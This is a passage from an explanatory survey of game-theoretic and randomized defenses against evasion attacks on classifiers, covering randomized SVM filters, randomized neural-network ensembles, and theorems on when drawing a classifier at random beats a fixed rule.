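Rota Bulò and colleagues changed this game by letting both players randomize, because Biggio, Fumera and Roli had argued in 2008 that an attacker who is unsure of the filter will choose a less effective attack. They expected randomness to make the simulated attacker less extreme, which would give a better balance between catching attacks and letting legitimate inputs through.

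The defender draws each weight $w_j$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The attacker similarly draws each feature of each modified message. What the players choose are the means and standard deviations, and each minimizes its expected cost. For the defender, this is

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\|\mu\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2\right)+\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\bigr)\right]$$

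where $b$ is an offset that plays the role of the threshold and is also random. The expression inside the expectation is the hinge loss, the usual loss of an SVM. It is zero if the score is on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the score falls short.

The expectation has no simple formula because the score multiplies random weights by random features. With many features, though, the score roughly follows a bell curve. If the shortfall $1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected hinge loss is approximately

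$$h(m,s)=s\,\varphi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)+m\,\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve.

The algorithm searches for an equilibrium using extragradient descent. It starts from random means and standard deviations and calculates which small changes would reduce each player's loss. It takes a trial step in that direction, repeats the calculation there, and uses the new result to update the original values. It moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit. The algorithm stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next.

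Rota Bulò and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists. They did not prove that it is unique, because an ordinary SVM has no penalty on the offset. They could have added one or increased the other penalties, but decided against it because stronger penalties would have limited both players and probably produced a less secure filter.

### Why the randomness disappears

The proof that an equilibrium exists relies on the defender's cost being convex. The same property removes the reason to randomize. From the formulas in the paper, the effect of increasing one standard deviation $\sigma_j$ on the defender's cost is

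$$\frac{\partial\,\text{cost}}{\partial \sigma_j}=\sigma_j\left[\rho+\sum_i \frac{\varphi(m_i/s_i)}{s_i}\,\mathbb{E}\left[x_{ij}^2\right]\right]$$

Nothing on the right-hand side can be negative, and both $\rho$ and $\sigma_j$ are greater than zero, so the cost always rises with $\sigma_j$, whatever the attacker does. The defender's best response is therefore to make every standard deviation as small as possible, including at equilibrium. Rota Bulò and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas.

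This would happen even without the approximation. With any convex loss, including the exact hinge loss, an unlucky draw of the weights raises the loss at least as much as an equally large lucky draw lowers it. Variation also increases the penalty on $\sigma$.

The experiments kept the variance of each weight between one millionth and one thousandth, and the lower limit stopped the randomness from disappearing entirely. At equilibrium the variance should be one millionth, a standard deviation of 0.001. If a message contains 100 of the words the filter uses, its score then has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The filter is trained to keep scores at least 1 away from the boundary, so the random draw affects only the few messages very close to it. At the upper limit, the standard deviation of the score would have been about 0.32, which is enough to matter.

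This seems to contradict the earlier games, where randomizing often helped. One reason is that the hinge loss is a poor measure of what a random filter achieves. For example, the average filter might give a spam message a score of −0.5 and let it through.

| Standard deviation of the score | Expected hinge loss | Chance that the filter flags the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.53 | 31% |
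| 2 | 1.76 | 40% |
| 3 | 2.09 | 43% |

With a standard deviation of 1, the filter catches nearly a third of these messages instead of none, but the loss is slightly higher. The loss depends on how far a message is on the wrong side, so the draws that let it through by a wide margin outweigh the ones that catch it. The same randomness would also block 31% of legitimate messages with a score of −0.5. A defender would have to weigh the extra messages caught against the legitimate ones blocked, but the randomness raises the hinge loss for both kinds of message.

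The variance might play some role in this game if the defender committed first. In a simultaneous game, the defender takes the attack as given and cannot use randomness to change it. In the threshold game of Lisý and colleagues, a defender who commits first can make strong attacks unattractive.

The attacker's cost is also convex, so the attacker doesn't want to randomize either. The lower limit on the attacker's variance was higher, at one thousandth, or a standard deviation of about 0.03 for features between 0 and 1. This forced noise might have led the defender to spread the filter's weights more evenly, because it makes the score vary more if a few weights are large than if many are small. But a defender could get much the same effect by increasing the penalty on large weights in a fixed filter.

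### Tests against an attacker who knows the weights

Rota Bulò and colleagues tested their filter on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files. They compared it with an ordinary SVM, the equilibrium SVM of Brückner and colleagues, and Invar-SVM, which trains a fixed filter against the worst changes an attacker could make to a limited number of features.

They measured the share of attacks that each filter detected at a false positive rate of 1%. The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge of the filter and made the most damaging change within a given distance of the original input. When features were either present or absent, the attacker changed those with the largest weights first. The researchers chose this attack partly to test the filters against an opponent who didn't play the equilibrium strategy.

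In the digit tests, the filters had to tell 1 from 3 and 6 from 7 using the brightness of 784 pixels. All four detected nearly every unmodified attacking digit. Under attack, the new filter did about as well as the equilibrium SVM on 1 and 3. On 6 and 7, it did about as well as Invar-SVM, which was more robust than the equilibrium SVM on that pair. The digits make the attacks visible, although they are not a real security problem. An attacker had to make a digit look more like the other one in the pair to fool a robust filter.

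For spam, the researchers used 1,000 word features from the TREC 2007 collection. They drew 1,000 training messages and 1,000 tuning messages from the first 5,000, and about 2,000 test messages from the next 5,000. Again, all the filters did similarly well without an attack. As the attacker changed more words, only the new filter and Invar-SVM did better than the ordinary SVM. The equilibrium SVM did not, although it had beaten the ordinary SVM on the same collection in the 2012 tests, which used a different attack that it was designed for.

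The PDF test used 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, with 114 features, each recording whether a file contains a certain keyword. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the malicious code. The new filter and Invar-SVM were again significantly more robust than the other two, but they detected slightly fewer unmodified attacks.

The attacker knew the filter, so surprise can't explain these gains. For spam, Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute them to the new filter and Invar-SVM both spreading their weights more evenly over the words. Biggio and colleagues had already found in 2010 that more even weights make fixed filters harder to evade.

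Weights can be spread evenly without a random draw, and the experiments included a more direct cause, a cap on the size of the new filter's average weights. The researchers set the cap at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 1, depending on tuning. If no weight exceeds 0.05, a spammer whose message is 0.5 above the threshold has to change at least ten words. Without a cap, one word might be enough. The researchers tuned both methods for average robustness across attacks of different strengths, but the equilibrium SVM had no comparable setting to tune. The cap alone might therefore explain much of the difference between the two.

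Rota Bulò and colleagues write that the relationship between the robustness and the use of probability distributions "remains an interesting future question". One test would be to train the same filter with the same cap but no variance. If it resists the attacks equally well, the randomness contributed nothing to these results. Testing whether unpredictability itself helps would require a different attacker, who knows the bell curves but not the weights drawn from them, and a variance large enough for the draw to matter.

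## Mixing neural networks: does chance beat the best single model?

Since 2017, researchers have tested classifiers that choose at random among image-recognition networks, against attackers who know the candidate networks and their probabilities but not which one will be drawn. Early studies reported large gains, but a stricter test in 2022 showed that the randomized classifiers were weaker than a good single network. Later theory partly explains this result by showing that when the decision is yes or no and the attacker faces no penalty for small changes, some fixed rule always does at least as well as the random draw.

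### Small changes at no cost

A neural network can misclassify an image after a change too small for people to notice. In the image version of the game, the attacker may change each image by up to a fixed amount $\epsilon$, measured for instance by the largest change to any pixel. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, the evasion cost $W$ is zero up to this limit and infinite beyond it. The attacker may alter images of every class, whereas a spammer can alter only spam. The game is zero-sum because the attacker wants exactly the errors that the defender wants to avoid.

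The risk of a classifier is its error rate under the best possible attack:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \Pr\left(\text{the classifier gives } x' \text{ a label other than } y\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $y$ its correct label. The probability comes from the defender's draw, which the attacker can neither see nor influence. For a fixed classifier, this probability is always 0 or 1.

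### Odds from a table of known attacks

In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) modeled a defender who randomly draws one of several networks for each image. The model is a Stackelberg game with two types of user. Legitimate users send ordinary images, while attackers know the odds of drawing each network and pick the attack that works best against those odds. There is one attack for each network, designed to mislead that network. Sengupta and colleagues measured how often each attack misleads each network, and used an optimization program to compute the odds from the results.

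They tried three networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and six on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The table shows accuracies derived from their measurements. "Best odds" are the odds they computed for a defender who receives only attacks.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network, no attack | 99.1% | 95.5% |
| Best odds, no attack | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Best single network, worst attack | 11.6% | 22.2% |
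| Equal odds, worst attack | 24.5% | 35.4% |
| Best odds, worst attack | 29.2% | 41.9% |

The accuracy loss is 0.3 points for digits and 3.8 points for photographs. At these odds, the random draw beats each individual network if attacks make up more than about 2% of the digits or 13% of the photographs. If attacks are very rare, the defender should use the most accurate network.

The gains are limited because an attack on one network often works on the others. The attack designed for the first digit network misled it 88% of the time and misled each of the other two about 64% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues use the term differential immunity for the property that an attack on one network often fails on the others. They measure it on a scale from 0 to 1 by how much an attack's success varies between networks, and their two sets scored only 0.29 and 0.34. The best mix for photographs never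 uses the network VGG-16, which has nearly the same weaknesses as the larger VGG-19.

Sengupta and colleagues also combined the draw with adversarial training, in which the defender trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. They did this for the three digit networks and added a stronger attack. The best single network then misclassified 20% of images in the worst case. The paper reports about 24% for MTDeep, which would make the draw worse than the best single network, but this seems to be the result for equal odds. According to the published table, a defender who uses one network 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would misclassify 16%. These differences mean little because the researchers tried the stronger attack on only 20 images, so 20% is four images.

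### Attacks on the whole set at once

Each attack on MTDeep's list targets one network. An attacker who knows all the networks could instead look for a change to the input that misleads several of them at once. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises this objection to drawing from only three to six known models. The same objection applies to *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which lists existing attacks and defenses and solves the resulting zero-sum game by linear programming. The mixing probabilities guarantee a result only against the listed attacks.

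Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, let the attacker use any change within the limit and randomize over several changes. The attacker tries to minimize the accuracy of the best network in the set. This also limits the accuracy of a mixture, which is an average of its members' accuracies and so can't exceed the highest of them.

The experiment used five publicly available ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Drawing a network at random seems promising against attacks designed for a single network, since even the best of these left at least one network correct on 99% of the photographs. Attacking the average of the five networks lowered this figure to 55%, and choosing one change per photograph to work against all five lowered it to 36%. When the attacker chose at random among several changes to each photograph, it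 fell to 24.2%. No random draw from these five networks could have done better than that, even with different odds for each photograph.

The results were similar for five linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Perdomo and Singer trained each on a different random quarter of the pixels to make them as dissimilar as possible, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with SpamAssassin's rules. The best random attack still reduced the figure to 16.8%.

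A very large set of models might offer some protection, because finding the best attack is NP-hard if the number of models grows with the size of the input, even for linear models with two classes. But if a single change fools all the linear models, an attacker can find such a change efficiently, and Perdomo and Singer report that one often existed in their experiments.

### Early gains and a stricter test

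In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot and colleagues made a theoretical case for randomizing the classifier when there are two classes. They first gave an example in which attacks without a penalty lead to a stable pair of fixed strategies. The attacker pushes every image as far as possible toward the decision boundary, and the defender can do no better than leave the boundary where it is. Pinot and colleagues considered this attacker unrealistic because it alters images even when it has nothing to gain, so they added a penalty, either for each altered image or for the average size of the changes.

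With a penalty, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, because the attacker alters only the images it can move across the boundary. Suppose the classifier labels everything on the left "cat" and everything on the right "dog". The attacker moves all the nearby cats to the right, so only dogs remain in the strip just left of the boundary. The defender should then relabel that strip "dog", and the attacker has to respond again. Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any fixed classifier, some mixture does better against this kind of attacker.

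They built such a mixture with one step of boosting, a method that adds a second classifier to make up for the errors of the first. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 55% of the images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a single network with adversarial training. Under another attack, the figures were 53% and 35%. A year later, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proved that the game does have an equilibrium if the defender may randomize, and proposed another training method.

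Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then questioned whether the experimental gains were real. They showed that the usual test attacks are poorly suited to randomized ensembles, which draw one model from a finite set, and give "a false sense of security". Against an attack designed for them, randomized ensembles were more vulnerable than a single network with ordinary adversarial training, across a variety of network designs, training methods and data sets. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, write that this work showed that existing training methods for randomized ensembles, including those of Pinot and Meunier and their colleagues, are inadequate. The 55% on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably too high.

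### When a draw beats every model in the set

Drawing a classifier at random may still help, despite these results. Suppose filters A and B each flag 4% of legitimate messages, never the same ones. An attacker can write two variants of a malicious message. A misses only the first variant, and B misses only the second.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0% | 4% |
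| A or B by coin toss | 50% | 4% |
| Flag if either filter does | 100% | 8% |
| Flag only if both filters do | 0% | 0% |

A defender who has to use A, B or a mixture should toss the coin. Tossing it catches half of the attacks with no more false alarms than either filter alone. A defender who can run both filters on every message can instead flag whatever either filter flags. This catches every attack but produces the false alarms of both filters.

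Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the situation in the first two rows a matching penny configuration, after the game of matching pennies. Each model is vulnerable, but no single change fools both. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the risks of the two models, with $R_2$ the lower one, and let $M$ be the share of inputs in this configuration. If the defender uses model 1 with probability $p$, the risk of the mixture is

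$$p\,R_1 + (1-p)\,R_2 - M\min(p,\,1-p)$$

This has the same form as Vorobeychik and Li's baseline, so the solution also jumps from one strategy to another. Equal odds are best if $M$ is greater than $R_1 - R_2$, and otherwise using model 2 alone is best. For example, if the models misclassify 60% and 50% of inputs under attack, equal odds are best only if more than 10% of the inputs are in a matching penny configuration. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) studied this two-model case in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* and also derived upper and lower bounds on the risk of larger ensembles.

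Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that a mixture's risk is the average risk of its members minus a gap. For each input, they take the probability of drawing a model that an attacker could fool with a change tailored to that model, and subtract the highest probability of fooling the drawn model with a single change chosen before the draw. The gap is the average of this difference over all inputs. The gap is never negative, so a mixture is never worse than the average of its members. But even when the gap is positive, the mixture can easily be worse than its best member, and worse still than a strong network outside the mixture, such as one with adversarial training.

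A random draw can beat the best single model by the largest possible margin, even when the attacker can fool every model in the set. In one of the paper's examples, the data consist of a single point, and each linear classifier in an infinite set misclassifies exactly one point within the attacker's reach, a different one for each classifier. The attacker can fool any one classifier, but a uniform random draw from the set is right with probability 1. A rule that always gives the correct label would do equally well, so the draw has an advantage only because the set doesn't contain that rule.

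Models with parallel decision boundaries, such as one detector with different thresholds, are at the other extreme. If two of them are vulnerable to an attack on the same input, a single change to that input can fool both. The gap is then zero, so against an attack that carries no penalty, drawing a threshold at random never beats using the best single threshold.

### Why a fixed rule is enough with two classes

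Flagging every input that either filter flags is a special case of a general argument. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a randomized classifier flags input $x$. An attacker with a malicious input looks for the version within reach that has the lowest $h$. If this lowest value is $m$, the attack gets through with probability $1-m$.

Consider now the fixed rule "flag $x$ if $h(x)$ exceeds $a$". The attacker can get past it if $m$ is at most $a$. If the defender drew $a$ uniformly between 0 and 1, this would happen with probability $1-m$, exactly as before. A legitimate input would also have the same probability $h(x)$ of being flagged. (In the image game, attackers may alter these inputs too. They look for the highest $h$ in reach, and the same reasoning applies.) The risk of the randomized classifier is therefore the average of the risks of the fixed rules:

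$$R(h) = \int_0^1 R(h_a)\,da$$

where $h_a$ is the rule with threshold $a$. An average can't be lower than everything that goes into it, so at least one of the fixed rules does as well as the randomized classifier or better. Keeping $a$ secret doesn't help the defender, because the version with the lowest $h$ is the best attack against every threshold.

In the example with filters A and B, a coin toss gives three values of $h$: 0, 1/2 and 1. Thresholds below 1/2 flag whatever either filter flags, and thresholds of 1/2 or more flag only what both flag. The coin toss catches 50% of attacks and flags 4% of legitimate messages, halfway between the two fixed rules, so it is never better than both. If all errors count equally, flagging when either filter does is best when attacks make up more than about 7% of messages, and flagging only when both do is best below that.

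Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved this result for any randomized classifier with two classes. The equation holds exactly if $h$ is continuous or takes finitely many values. Otherwise the fixed rules' average risk may be even lower than the randomized classifier's. In their setting, the attacker knows $h$ but not the draw and can make any change within the limit without penalty, and the defender wants to minimize the expected number of errors. They count one attempt per input, although an attacker who can try repeatedly does better against a random draw.

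One of their examples shows how much a fixed rule can gain. One input makes up half of the data and belongs to class 1, while three others each make up a sixth and belong to class 0. No linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. Two linear classifiers that reach this value have different weak spots, and a coin toss between them lowers the risk to 1/4. Assigning an input to class 1 only if both classifiers do lowers the risk to zero, because no attack within the limit succeeds. Assigning it to class 1 if either classifier does gives a risk of 1/2, so the risks of these two rules average to 1/4, the same as the coin toss.

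The better rule has a corner in its boundary, so it isn't linear. The theorem's main practical condition is that the defender must be able to use such rules from outside the original set. For a draw from $N$ models with equal odds, there are only $N$ rules to test, and each is a vote, such as flagging an input if at least two of the models do. Unequal odds lead to weighted votes, of which there are at most $2^N$. Drawing from the original set never helps if it already contains every rule formed by combining its members with "and" and "or".

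Some defenses add random noise to the input instead of drawing a model at random. The corresponding fixed rule flags an input if the probability of a positive verdict, over the noise, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one half, this is randomized smoothing, which is meant to give a fixed verdict despite its name. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another way to remove the randomness, by drawing the random values in advance and taking a majority vote of the resulting verdicts.

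Voting takes more computation than a randomized ensemble, because the defender has to run every model on every input instead of just one drawn at random. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, this low overhead was part of the appeal of randomized ensembles for systems with limited resources.

A limit on false alarms can also make randomizing worthwhile. Suppose the defender in the example may flag at most 4% of legitimate messages. Flagging every message that either filter flags would exceed this limit, and flagging only the messages that both flag would catch no attacks. Choosing between the filters by coin toss stays within the limit and catches half of the attacks. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the total number of errors.

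The argument applies beyond images. For example, it holds for a filter that blocks or allows requests to a chatbot, as long as users can reword a request without penalty and the new wording works equally well for them.

### When evasion has a price

The argument fails if the attacker's best input depends on the threshold, which happens whenever the attacker weighs the risk of detection against the reward or the cost of a change. In the three-reward example, the attacker settles for an input worth 2 against one threshold and an input worth 1 against a lower one.

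Suppose a spammer earns 1 if a message gets through, and can pay 0.6 to make it indistinguishable from legitimate mail. A fixed filter catches nothing, because the spammer can send the original if the filter lets it through, or pay for the disguise and still earn 0.4 if it doesn't. But if the filter randomly flags the original half of the time, the spammer earns more by sending it undisguised, 0.5 on average, and the filter catches half of the spam. The defender can raise this to just under 60% before the disguise becomes worthwhile. If the disguise were free, the spammer would always use it, and neither a fixed nor a randomized filter would catch anything.

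The penalty that Pinot and colleagues use in *Randomization matters* works in a similar way, which is why their theorem doesn't contradict that of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues. Both theorems are about two classes, but only the one in *Randomization matters* penalizes the attacker for changes. Pinot and colleagues also count the penalty in the defender's favor to keep the game zero-sum, so the mixture's advantage may be different for a mail provider.

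This also explains why Lisý and colleagues could reduce the defender's losses by drawing a threshold at random, even though the thresholds of a single detector have parallel boundaries. Their attackers gave up part of the reward when they chose a weaker attack. Biggio and colleagues' simulated spammer was penalized for each change to a rule's score, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a vote among their hundred filters would have beaten the secret draw.

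*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) derives equilibrium odds for a defender with two classifiers when attacking has a cost. Classifier 1 is more accurate on ordinary inputs, and classifier 2 is more robust. If they are right on shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of attacked inputs, and an attack costs a fraction $\mu$ of what it earns when it succeeds, the defender uses classifier 1 with probability

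$$\frac{r_2 - 1 + \mu}{r_2 - r_1}$$

At these probabilities, an attack's success rate equals its cost, so the attacker is indifferent between attacking and doing nothing. For example, if $r_1$ is 10%, $r_2$ is 50% and $\mu$ is 0.6, the defender should use the accurate classifier 25% of the time. If the defender always used the robust one, the attacker would stop attacking, and the defender would then want to switch to the accurate one.

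If the defender commits first, it can deter attacks altogether by using the accurate classifier slightly less than 25% of the time and the robust one otherwise. If the accurate classifier is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and the robust one on 87%, the mix is right on about 89%, compared with 87% for the robust classifier alone. Deterrence works only if the penalty for attacking, $\mu$, is large enough. In this example, the attacker gains by attacking under any mix if $\mu$ is below 0.5. With no penalty, no mix can deter attacks.

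### More than two classes

The theorem doesn't cover the experiments with digits and photographs, which had three or more classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point to a known three-class example in which a draw beats every fixed classifier, including ones that no one could train in practice. It has three images, each of a different class, and the attacker can make any two of them identical, but not all three at once. A fixed classifier must give one label to each altered image that two classes share, so it can protect only one of the three originals, and its risk is 2/3. A randomized classifier can choose between the two possible labels by coin toss, which lowers the risk to 1/2. Both classifiers are always right when nobody attacks, so the draw loses no accuracy here.

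In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study when such cases arise. They draw a graph whose points are images, and connect two images if they belong to different classes and the attacker can make them identical. A fixed classifier can protect only a set of images with no connections between them, while a randomized one can protect each image with some probability, as long as the probabilities for any group of connected images that can all be made identical add up to at most 1.

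Another example is five images in a ring, each connected to its two neighbors. Any three of them include a pair of neighbors, so a fixed classifier can protect at most two and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can protect each image half of the time, so its risk is 1/2. The gain can be much larger with more classes. If there are $K$ images of different classes, and the attacker can make any two of them identical but never three, a fixed classifier can protect only one image, while a randomized one can protect half of them on average. With ten classes, randomizing reduces the risk from 90% to 50%.

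For a given set of images, randomizing can help only if the graph has at least one of two features. The first is a group in which the attacker can make any two images identical but not all of them at once, as in the three-class example. The second is a ring of an odd number of images, at least five, with no connections across it, or the same images connected exactly where the ring has no connections. If the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel, as it often does, the first feature can't occur. With two classes, neither feature can occur, which confirms the earlier theorem.

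These features are necessary for a gain but don't guarantee one, because it also depends on how common each image is. Checking whether the gain reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large data set. If no two images of different classes are close enough for the attacker to make them identical, the best fixed classifier has zero risk. Errors under attack then come from weaknesses in the networks the defender managed to train, and choosing among them at random can help only by compensating for those weaknesses.
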